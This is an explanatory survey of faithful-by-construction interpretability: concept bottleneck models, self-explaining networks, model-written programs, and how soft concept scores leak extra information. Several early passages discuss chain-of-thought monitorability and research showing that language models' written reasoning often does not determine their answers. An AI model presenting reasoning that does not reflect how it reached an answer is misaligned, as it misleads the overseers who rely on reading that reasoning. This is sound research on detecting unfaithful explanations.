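# Concept bottlenecks, self-explaining networks and model-written programs: what leaks through an inspectable intermediate

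## What does "faithful by construction" guarantee?

An explanation of a model's output is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached that output. Most explanations don't guarantee this, because one computation produces the answer and another produces the explanation. Some designs tie the two together by routing every prediction through something a person can inspect: a list of named concepts, an excerpt of the input, or a short program that a computer then runs. Researchers call these designs *faithful by construction*, a term with a precise meaning that covers less than most people would expect.

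The practical appeal of an inspectable intermediate is that a person can correct it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) imagine a radiologist who notices that a model mistook an artifact on an x-ray for a bone spur, corrects that one item, and gets a new diagnosis. With large language models, the usual substitute is to read the reasoning they write before answering. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) report that developers now describe this as getting harder, and that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests for whether the reasoning is faithful.

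### Faithful and plausible explanations

This section takes its terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) that separates two properties other researchers kept conflating. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it reflects what the model did. Suppose a developer adds a component that justifies each prediction, and trains it on justifications written by humans. The component will learn to produce text that sounds like a human giving reasons, but nothing in its training connects that text to what the model computed. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that the judge would take a convincing explanation for the actual basis of the prediction.

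Asking people whether an explanation looks right, or checking whether it helps them, doesn't test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still distinguishes faithfulness from these other qualities, and treats validating it as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

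Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out steps and then an answer, runs straight into this. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. John has 13 Lego sets and sells them for $15 each. He buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left. How many sets does he still have? The games and the leftover money come to $165, which is eleven sets, so he has 2. The model's chain multiplies 13 by 15 to get $195, multiplies 8 by 20 to get $160, adds the leftover $5 to the $195 to get $200, and then gives the answer as 0. No zero appears anywhere in the steps. (A generous reader could extract one from the opening step, which has John selling all thirteen sets. But then the video games and the $200 do no work at all.)

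This can happen because the model writes the steps and the answer as one continuous string. When it gets to the answer, the original question is still in its input alongside the steps, and nothing forces it to use the steps. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested how often models use the steps. They took five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) and four tasks with two possible answers. For each pairing of model and task, they picked 50 correctly answered examples and replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 pairings, at most 20% of the answers changed. They could also predict the answer from the network's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning, scoring above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On logical deduction, however, the predictions scored only 0.69 to 0.88,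 and four of the five models were more accurate when they wrote the steps out.

Those are small models on short questions, so the rates probably don't transfer to current reasoning models, which write much longer traces. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studied three such models, using only traces in which the reasoning affected the output. The answer typically settled within a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the trace than the end. In one of the models, on competition mathematics, corrupting a fifth of the numbers before that point left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the same corruption after it. So only part of the text affects the answer, and the wording is a poor guide to which part, because the text after the answer settles is full of sentences in which the model appears to doubt and recheck itself.

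Written explanations can still be informative on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed explanations from 18 models to other models, which had to predict what the explaining model would answer on a slightly different case. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, but they also led every predictor to the wrong answer in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. A person reading a particular explanation has no good way to tell whether it is misleading.

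### The scheme and the guarantee

Faithful-by-construction designs deal with this by taking the question away from whatever produces the answer. They share a common scheme:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \text{encoder} \;\longrightarrow\; z \;\longrightarrow\; \text{reader} \;\longrightarrow\; y$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is the model's output. The *encoder* turns $x$ into an *intermediate* $z$ that a person can inspect, and the *reader* turns $z$ into $y$.

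In the bird classifier of Koh and colleagues, $x$ is a photograph. The encoder, a neural network trained on photographs labelled with both features and species, produces $z$, a set of 112 scores for features such as wing colour and beak shape. The reader is a single layer of weights that combines these into a score for each of 200 species, and $y$ is the species with the highest score.

For a word problem the parts look quite different. Lyu and colleagues ask how many cars are in a parking lot if there are 3 and 2 more arrive. The encoder is a language model, and (leaving out its comments) it writes this:

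```
n_cars_begin = 3
n_cars_arrive = 2
n_cars_total = n_cars_begin + n_cars_arrive
```

The program is $z$, the reader is an ordinary Python interpreter, and $y$ is 5.

Both designs guarantee that **$y$ depends on $x$ only through $z$**. Koh and colleagues write that the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". Two photographs that produce the same 112 scores get the same species label, however different they look. If someone edits a score, the output changes exactly as the reader's weights determine.

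The guarantee fails if the design includes a *bypass*, meaning extra unlabelled units that the reader may also use. It also fails in designs that merely include concepts. Koh and colleagues mention two of these. In one, the network predicts concepts as a side task and computes the label separately, so editing a concept doesn't change the label. In the other, the network predicts the label from both the concepts and the raw input. Editing a concept then has some effect, but the input still reaches the label through a *side channel*, so nobody can isolate what a single concept contributes.

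Faithfulness depends as much on what computes the answer from the intermediate as on the choice of intermediate. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) had six language models write Python programs for 1,113 algorithmic problems. Each program was then either simulated in words by the model or executed by a real Python runtime. Accuracy was about 17% with simulation and 49% with the runtime. In roughly 35% of the paired runs, exactly one of the two answers was right, so the model's answer differed from its own program's output at least that often. A program is a faithful explanation of an answer when an interpreter ran it to get that answer. If the language model only wrote the program before answering, the program is no more guaranteed to be faithful than any other chain of thought.

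### Measuring information: a coin flip

Much of the research on these designs concerns how much information $z$ carries, and about what. Two quantities from information theory make this precise.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty, in bits. Someone flips a fair coin out of sight. Before anyone looks, the entropy of the result is 1 bit, which is the uncertainty that one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers would settle. For a coin that always lands heads it is 0. In general

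$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend saw the coin and reports the result. If the friend is always truthful, the report removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between report and coin is 1 bit. If the friend answers at random, it is 0. If the friend is right nine times out of ten, whichever way the coin fell, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the report, so the report carries about 0.53 bits. The formula is

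$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

where $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $Z$ is known.

The guarantee can be written as $I(X;Y \mid Z) = 0$, which means that once the intermediate $Z$ is known, the input $X$ gives no further information about the output $Y$. Here $Y$ is the model's prediction; the photograph may well contain more information about the bird's true species than the scores do. The guarantee implies that the output can't carry more information about the input than the intermediate does, so a small intermediate limits how much information about the input can reach the output.

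Picking one species out of 200 takes at most $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. A layer of 112 yes-or-no values can hold up to 112 bits, and a layer of real-valued scores can hold more. Such a layer could in principle encode the species several times over in a way that has nothing to do with wings or beaks.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out early on that calling a design inherently interpretable does little to show that it is. "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise," they wrote. They wanted researchers to hold such designs to the same tests as any other explanation and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A guarantee of faithfulness either holds or fails, but explanations that fall short of it can still be more or less faithful.

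The guarantee does not ensure that $z$ means what its labels say. The bird classifier would output the same species if someone shuffled the names of all 112 features, because the names are not part of the reader's input. Python would still print 5 if the second variable were `n_cars_leaving`. Lyu and colleagues have their model mix English comments in with the code to help people follow it, but the interpreter skips comments, so the guarantee covers only the code. Whether a label fits has to be measured. Koh and colleagues compare the predicted features with the true ones on held-out pictures, and they add that a skewed set of pictures can make a network look accurate when it has only learned something that tends to accompany the feature.

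Even a layer of accurate labels can carry information that the labels don't describe. Scores of 0.93 and 0.97 for black wings both mean "yes" to a person, but the reader model receives two different numbers and may treat them differently. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe the same possibility for systems that select an excerpt from a text and classify the text from that excerpt alone. The encoder could pick a passage near the beginning for one class and near the end for another, and the reader could go by position and ignore the words. They call this a *Trojan explanation*. It counts as faithful by the standard in use at the time, since the excerpt was provably the only thing the reader saw.

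The guarantee doesn't cover how the encoder works. An encoder may settle on an answer in some other way, then produce whatever $z$ will lead the reader to it. The second Jacovi and Goldberg paper calls this a dominant selector, and the excerpt it selects can look sensible. Lyu and colleagues concede that the step in which their language model translates the question into a program is "still opaque". This hardly matters in the parking-lot case, because anyone can check the 3 and the 2 against the question. But the model could also have written a single line, `print(5)`. The interpreter would run it, the output would depend on the question only through the program, and the guarantee would still hold. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports some programs like this, which print an answer the model had already worked out in its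 reasoning trace.

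## How do concept bottleneck models and self-explaining networks work?

The bird classifier described above, from 2020, is a *concept bottleneck model*, or CBM. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposed the *self-explaining neural network*, or SENN, which learns its own concepts during training and also outputs a weight for each concept on each input. Both designs compute the prediction from the explanation, but a SENN's explanation includes these weights, which a second network computes from the whole input, so they can contain information about the answer that the concepts lack.

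### Training a concept bottleneck

Each training example for a CBM consists of an input $x$, its true concepts $c$ and its label $y$. The encoder $g$ predicts the concepts from the input, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and the reader $f$, which this literature calls the label predictor, predicts the label from those concepts, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. Koh and colleagues build a CBM from an ordinary image network by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for each concept that its unit gets wrong. After training, the model needs only $x$ as input.

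Training minimises a concept loss $L_C$, which measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, and a task loss $L_Y$, which does the same for the label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining these losses, which differ in what the reader is given as input during training.

*Independent* training fits the encoder and the reader separately. The reader learns from the true concepts, and it meets the encoder's imperfect predictions only when someone uses the finished model. *Sequential* training fits the encoder first, freezes it, and trains the reader on its predictions, so the reader can learn to put less weight on a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

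$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big).$$

In joint training, the encoder and the reader adjust to each other. The task loss also changes the encoder, so its concept scores can shift in whatever direction improves the reader's predictions. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes wrong concepts. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow middle layer, and as $\lambda$ grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training.

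The encoder scores each yes-or-no concept with a *logit*, a real number that is positive for yes, negative for no, and further from zero when the prediction is more confident. Sequential and joint readers train on these logits, while an independent reader trains on zeros and ones.

### Birds and knees

The bird experiments used 11,788 photographs. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts had labelled the features, and their labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. Each species therefore has one fixed list of features, and an independently trained reader learns from at most 200 different lists.

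The knee experiments used 36,369 x-rays from 4,172 patients. The model predicted ten concepts that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Two knees with the same severity can have different concept grades. The table gives the error on held-out images. For knees, this is the root mean square error, which is roughly how many grades a typical prediction is off by.

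| Training | What the reader learns from | Wrong species | Knee error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | predictions of a finished encoder | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | predictions of an encoder that is still learning | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee X-ray task, where a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. On the bird identification task, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

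All three bird models predicted individual features with an error of about 3%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only about one feature in ten is present in a typical bird, so a model that always answered no would be wrong about 10% of the time. The joint model's feature error was only slightly lower than the sequential model's (3.1% against 3.4%), but its species error was more than four points lower. That may be an early sign of leakage, meaning that the scores contain information beyond what the concepts are supposed to mean.

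Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model from misleading backgrounds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for the test. The standard network misclassified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the three CBMs. Many species share any given feature, so the encoder is trained on black wings against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate the wings with any one of them. The researchers call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help similarly.

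### Correcting a concept

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and recomputes the output. The true value can be substituted directly in the knee task, but in the bird task a person's yes or no must first be converted to a logit, because the part of the model that predicts the output from the concepts takes logits as input.

Suppose a photograph shows a bird of species A, which has black wings, and the model confuses it with species B, which has brown ones. (The numbers here are invented.) The encoder outputs −1 for black wings and +2 for brown wings. The reader gives A a weight of +0.5 on black and −0.5 on brown, and gives B the reverse. All the other features together add 2.0 to A and 1.5 to B. The scores are

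$$A = 2.0 + 0.5(-1) - 0.5(2) = 0.5, \qquad B = 1.5 - 0.5(-1) + 0.5(2) = 3.0,$$

and the model outputs B. A birdwatcher now says that the wings are black. The system looks up what a confident yes for black wings looks like in the training data, taking the 95th percentile of that logit, say +3. For brown wings it takes the 5th percentile, say −4. It changes both together because they answer a single question about wing colour. The reader then recomputes:

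$$A = 2.0 + 0.5(3) - 0.5(-4) = 5.5, \qquad B = 1.5 - 0.5(3) + 0.5(-4) = -2.0.$$

The output changes to A, and nothing about the photograph or the weights has changed.

In the knee experiments, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but they needed corrections to several groups of features, partly because Koh and colleagues picked the groups at random. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from radiologists or birdwatchers, which is equivalent to having a person who never makes a mistake make them.

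How well interventions work depends on how the model was trained. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its reader had learned from true concepts. With none corrected, it was slightly less accurate than the other two. Giving the true concepts to a joint knee model with a low $\lambda$ of 0.01 slightly *increased* its error. Its encoder had learned scores that were useful to the reader but didn't match the concepts, so the true values were the wrong input for that reader. For reasons that remain unexplained, interventions were also less effective when the knee reader was a single layer of weights instead of a small network, even though accuracy before the interventions was about the same.

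For this reason, researchers now measure a model's response to interventions separately. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists it alongside label accuracy and concept accuracy. A model can score well on both accuracies even if the part that predicts the label makes little proper use of the concepts, and interventions can expose this. Interventions are also useful for more than fixing errors. For example, a radiologist could enter a known bone spur before the model processes the x-ray.

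### A sum of relevances and concepts

CBMs need someone to choose the concepts and annotate thousands of examples with them. SENN does without this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from linear regression, where a prediction is a sum of features multiplied by fixed weights and anyone can read off what each feature contributed. They make two changes. Learned concepts $h_i(x)$ replace the raw features, and the weights become *relevances* $\theta_i(x)$, which a neural network computes afresh for each input:

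$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x).$$

The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts and their relevances. A classifier has a separate set of relevances for each class, and a concept's contribution to a class is its value multiplied by its relevance for that class. A concept with a negative value and a positive relevance therefore counts against the class.

They want explanations to have three properties. *Explicitness* means a person can understand the explanation immediately. *Faithfulness*, in their narrower sense, means the relevances reflect how much each concept matters to the prediction. *Stability* means similar inputs get similar explanations.

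Explicitness depends on the concepts, which come from an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks. The first compresses a picture into a few numbers, which are the concepts, and the second is trained to rebuild the picture from them. A further penalty favors using only a few concepts for any one picture. To show a person what a concept means, the system displays the training pictures on which that concept has its highest values.

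The faithfulness test for a self-explaining neural network (SENN) is to set each concept's relevance to zero in turn, measure how far the probability of the predicted class drops, and check whether the drops match the relevances. This suits SENN well because the network adds its terms together. But the test doesn't examine how the network arrived at the relevances.

Stability gets its own term in the training loss. If the relevances really were fixed weights, each would equal the rate at which the output changes as its concept changes. Enforcing that directly is hard, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola work back to the pixels with the chain rule and penalise the mismatch:

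$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \big\rVert.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ lists how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, and the matrix $J_h(x)$ does the same for each concept. When the penalty is zero, the output responds to a tiny change in the picture exactly as it would if the relevances stood still. The full training loss is the classification loss, plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, plus a weighted term for the autoencoder. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in joint CBM training.)

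On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, SENN classified 98.7% to 99.1% of the test pictures correctly, about as well as an ordinary network of its size. On COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending, it reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. Its explanations were more stable than those of popular methods that explain a trained model from outside. On small colour photographs, its accuracy was 78.6%. It classified one deer as a ship and, judging by its explanation, a blue background had counted against "deer".

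Four graduate students independently rebuilt the system from scratch for the review *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They reached similar accuracies, but accuracy fell considerably more than in the original as they raised the stability penalty. They also struggled to find an example whose explanation made sense, and the ones they found were not typical.

### The route through the relevances

After training, a CBM's reader applies the same weights to every input, so the concept scores determine the output. A SENN's weights, called relevances, are computed by a network that receives the whole input. The guarantee from the previous section, that $y$ depends on $x$ only through $z$, still holds if $z$ includes the relevances as well as the concepts. But that network can then classify the input itself and pass the result through the relevances.

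In the extreme case, the only concept equals 1 for every picture. The formula becomes $f(x) = \theta(x) \cdot 1 = \theta(x)$, so $\theta$ is an ordinary opaque classifier. Its "explanation" is a concept that is always present and a relevance equal to the class score.

The autoencoder rules out this exact case, since nobody can rebuild a picture from a constant. It doesn't close the route, though. Take any opaque classifier $F$ and any $k$ concepts that are never zero, and set

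$$\theta_i(x) = \frac{F(x)}{k\,h_i(x)}.$$

Each term of the sum is then $F(x)/k$, and the total is $F(x)$, so the concepts do not affect the result, however informative they are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that with unconstrained weights such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. They also rely mainly on $\theta$ for the model's power. In their version for colour photographs, the concept encoder has two convolutional layers and the relevance network has five.

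What stands in the way is the gradient penalty. The product rule splits the gradient of the output into a part that comes from changing concepts and a part that comes from changing relevances:

$$\nabla_x f = \sum_i \theta_i \nabla_x h_i + \sum_i h_i \nabla_x \theta_i.$$

The first sum is exactly what the penalty subtracts, so

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \Big\lVert \sum_i h_i(x)\, \nabla_x \theta_i(x) \Big\rVert.$$

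The penalty is the size of the change in output caused by changes in the relevances. With the constant concept, it reduces to $\lVert \nabla_x \theta(x) \rVert$, which is zero only where the classifier is flat. A heavy penalty therefore forces a network that computes everything in $\theta$ to stop responding to small changes in the picture, but a network that computes its output through the concepts can still respond to them.

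As $\lambda$ falls, this pressure weakens. On MNIST, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 raised accuracy from 98.7% to 99.11%, but slight changes to a single digit then produced explanations that varied widely and sometimes contradicted each other. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer the model without the penalty and miss that its explanations had become unreliable.

Even a large $\lambda$ leaves $\theta$ some room to vary. The formal definition of a SENN requires the relevances to be stable around every possible input, which would force $\theta$ to be constant if the concepts were constant, but training applies the penalty only at the training examples. A classifier that is nearly flat around each handwritten 7 and 2, but changes steeply in the empty space between them, would incur almost no penalty and could still do all its classifying in $\theta$. The penalty also applies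 to a weighted sum, so changes in different relevances can cancel out, and the relevance of a concept whose value is zero can vary freely.

A related design offers a way to check whether trained networks exploit this. In *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018) studied networks that generate a linear model from an input and apply it to a separate set of interpretable features, such as the word counts of a film review. If the weight generator were solving the task alone, corrupting the features would make no difference. Adding noise to the features or removing some of them lowered accuracy, so these networks did depend on the features. But their generator could only blend a limited set of linear models learned for the whole dataset. SENN has no such restriction, so the result doesn't carry over to it.

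### Changing the explanation and keeping the answer

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) asked whether SENN's explanations are as stable as its design intends. They trained a SENN with twelve concepts on MNIST and searched for small changes to an image, at most 0.3 per pixel, that would bring its concepts as close as possible to those of a different digit without changing the predicted label.

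In Zheng and colleagues' main example, the search produced an altered picture that still looks like a 9 and that the network still classifies as a 9, but its concepts are close to those of a 2. Across the test set, altered pictures typically ended up closer in their concepts to some picture of another digit than unaltered pictures were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. They attribute this to SENN's loss, which has a penalty meant to keep the relevances steady but nothing that requires the same of the concepts.

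SENN's measure of stability can't detect this problem. It divides the change in the relevances by the change in the concepts and takes the largest value among nearby inputs. An attack that changes the concepts a lot and the relevances very little makes this ratio smaller, which counts as more stable. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with a second system, which compares each picture with fifteen learned prototypes and weights the comparisons by fixed numbers. The system gets a perfect stability score because its weights never change, but they still altered a picture of a 2 so that its nearest prototype was a 0 while the predicted label stayed 2.

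They had expected the relevances to shift towards those of a 2 along with the concepts, and were puzzled that the relevances mostly stayed the same. This would make sense if the classification depended largely on the relevances. The altered picture has roughly the relevances of a 9 and roughly the concepts of a 2, and the network classifies it as a 9, so in this example the relevances seem to separate the two digits. This is only suggestive, because the search deliberately kept changes that preserved the label, and concepts "close to a 2" may still differ from those of a 2 in ways that could matter.

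Zheng and colleagues proposed adding a stability requirement for the concepts. Günther, Höhn and Schnuck added one in *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, and also trained the concepts to be similar for pictures of the same digit and different for pictures of different digits. Attacks then rarely moved a picture's concepts to those of another digit, and accuracy did not fall. However, the concepts now partly encode the label, which makes them a less independent account of why the network chose it.

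CBMs have the same weakness. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) altered inputs to make a model drop, add or swap concepts while keeping the same label. On a knee x-ray, an attacker could make the model report a severe bone spur without changing the overall grade, and a doctor might treat a problem that isn't there. Jointly trained concepts were easier to attack than sequentially trained ones. Sinha and colleagues think joint training lets the concepts pick up accidental correlations with the label. Results are more mixed for attacks that aim to change the label. In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), concept bottlenecks were more robust than standard networks when the attack altered the geometry of generated bird pictures, but less robust when it targeted the concepts.

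### Named and discovered concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) combines the two designs and identifies training data as the main difference between them. A CBM trains on inputs with both concepts and labels, while a SENN trains on inputs with labels only. A CBM's concepts are therefore named before training starts, whereas a person has to work out what a SENN's concepts are after its autoencoder has learned them.

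People can disagree about what a concept means even when they look at the same pictures. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe one of their digit concepts as diagonal strokes, while the student review reads it as a horizontal dash together with a diagonal stroke. The students add that showing the pictures with the highest values is an arbitrary choice, and that the pictures with the lowest values could suggest a different meaning. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compares a SENN's five digit concepts with a set of human ones. Three of them correlated reasonably well with a vertical line, a horizontal line and a loop (0.71, 0.71 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match). The other two matched none of the human concepts.

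On harder data, the concepts a SENN discovers may be no closer to human concepts than an ordinary network's internal representations are. Koh and colleagues trained a SENN on the knee x-rays and tried to recover the radiologists' ten concepts from its concept layer with a linear predictor. The average error was 0.68, the same as for a standard network, compared with about 0.53 for their bottleneck models.

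Users can also correct a CBM's concepts because they have names. If the model reports a bone spur that isn't there, a radiologist can check the knee and change the value. A SENN's concepts are unnamed, so a user has no true values to compare them with. The user can set a concept to zero and see how the output changes, but can't tell whether its original value was wrong.

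## How can a concept layer carry more than its concepts?

Suppose a label $y$ depends on a named concept $c$, such as whether a bird has black wings, and on an unnamed factor $u$. Both are fair coin flips, and $y$ is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes" ($y = c \;\text{XOR}\; u$). Knowing $c$ alone doesn't help predict $y$, so a concept bottleneck model whose only concept is $c$ should be right half the time.

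But suppose the encoder outputs these scores:

| $c$ | $u$ | Score | Score, rounded | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 | yes | no |
| yes | no | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| no | yes | 0.3 | no | yes |
| no | no | 0.1 | no | no |

Every score rounds to the correct concept, so concept accuracy is 100%. A reader that outputs "yes" for scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and "no" otherwise, also gets every label right. The true concept carries 0 bits of information about the label and the score carries 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit. (The reader has to be non-linear. As long as the scores round correctly, a single cutoff gets at most three of the four rows right.)

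Researchers call real-valued scores *soft concepts* and yes-or-no values *hard concepts*. If the model sets each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, $u$ disappears and accuracy falls back to 50%.

### Why joint training favours extra information

The usual training of a CBM doesn't rule out the scores in the table. It requires each unit to predict its concept, but not to contain only that concept, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A unit could encode the entire picture and still meet the requirement.

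The concept loss does penalise the leaky scores somewhat. For a yes-or-no concept, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. For a true "yes", a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.15 bits and a score of 0.7 gives 0.51, so the scores in the table have an average concept loss of 0.33 bits. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 would have no concept loss, but the reader would then have to guess $y$, which adds 1 bit of task loss. Joint training minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss, so it favours the leaky scores whenever $\lambda$ is below 3.

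Raising $\lambda$ is only a partial fix, because the encoder can leak information through smaller differences between scores. With scores of 0.999 and 0.99 for "yes", and 0.001 and 0.01 for "no", the average concept loss drops to about 0.008 bits, and leaking still lowers the total loss until $\lambda$ reaches about 125. In practice, a larger $\lambda$ does reduce leakage, because a real network has to find such a solution by gradual adjustment and needs a very sensitive reader to use it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose but levelled off above zero.

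The effect can be very large. Almudévar and colleagues tested CBMs on two sets of synthetic images in which the task was to name an object's shape and the concepts covered other properties, such as its colour. Ordinary CBMs named the shape correctly 99.9% and 100% of the time, while variants that passed on only yes-or-no concepts did so about 24% and 30% of the time.

### One concept in place of ten

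Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for extra information in the knee x-ray models. They trained single-concept CBMs, one for each of the ten concepts, and compared each with a "concept oracle", a reader that receives the concept's true value. A radiologist's grade for one feature of the knee gives some information about the severity of arthritis, but much less than all ten grades do. The table gives the error in predicted severity.

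| Model | One concept (lowest to highest error) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

Removing nine of the ten concepts barely increased the joint models' error. The single-concept joint model with the lowest error (0.44) used one of the least informative concepts, whose true value alone predicted severity with an error of 0.80 (the oracle error). The model's score for that concept must therefore have carried a lot of information about severity that was unrelated to the concept.

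The sequential and independent models stayed close to the oracle. Their encoders learn the concepts without any information about the severity, so training does not favor encoding anything beyond the concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only way to make a CBM work as intended.

They also used a standard attribution method to compare how much each concept contributed to the predicted species in the bird models. The sequential model's contributions agreed moderately with the oracle's ($R^2$ of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the joint model's agreed less (0.24). However, the joint model used a $\lambda$ of only 0.01, so its training put little weight on getting the concepts right.

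### Which pixels affect a score

The same researchers made *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three mapping methods they tried highlighted the leg for "leg colour". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar results, and also that different concepts often share nearly the same map. For one picture of a sparrow, a joint model's maps were nearly the same for the brown upper parts, the striped breast and the short bill.

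Joint training can't be the whole explanation, because the independent models had the same problem. The bird dataset's labels probably contribute. They give every bird of a species the same list of features, so an encoder can get the leg colour right by recognising the species from any part of the bird, even if the legs are out of the picture. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) raises this point and warns against assuming that CBMs would do the same on datasets that label each picture separately. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that existing saliency methods are a poor fit for CBMs.

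A score based on the wrong pixels doesn't necessarily leak. If the encoder recognises a crow by its beak and outputs a plain "yes" for black wings, the reader receives only the "yes". But such an encoder has already computed a lot of information about the species, and soft scores can pass some of that information to the reader.

### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the encoder separately doesn't solve the problem, so joint training isn't the only cause. Their task was to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test pictures, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every picture and gave no clue to whether a digit was odd or even.

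With sequential training, the encoder was trained only to predict the concepts. Half the digits were odd, so the model reading the encoder's output should have classified 50% of them correctly as odd or even, but it classified 69% correctly.

This works because a soft score depends on both which side of the encoder's *decision surface*, the boundary between "yes" and "no", a picture falls on and how far away it lies. A 9 looks a bit like a 4, so it might score 0.02 for "is a 4", while a 0 might score 0.0001 (both numbers are invented). Both scores mean "no", but the reader can use the difference to tell the 9 from the 0.

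Several such scores work rather like coordinates that locate a picture among the others. Mahinpei and colleagues found the direction along which their pictures varied most. A picture's position along that direction had a correlation of −0.72 with the score for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the score for "is a 5", and was enough on its own to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. The scores preserved some of the layout of the data, in which odd and even digits tend to lie in different places, even though the encoder had learned nothing about odd and even numbers.

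Mahinpei and colleagues showed this in a simpler experiment. They generated points on a plane and sorted them into three groups, which served as the concepts. The boundary between positive and negative labels cut across the groups, so a point's true group predicted its label only 74.5% of the time. The encoder identified the group correctly for 87.0% of the points. Yet a model trained on the encoder's outputs predicted 95.9% of the labels correctly, compared with 99.3% for a network trained directly on the points. When plotted, the outputs formed a slightly bent copy of the original plane.

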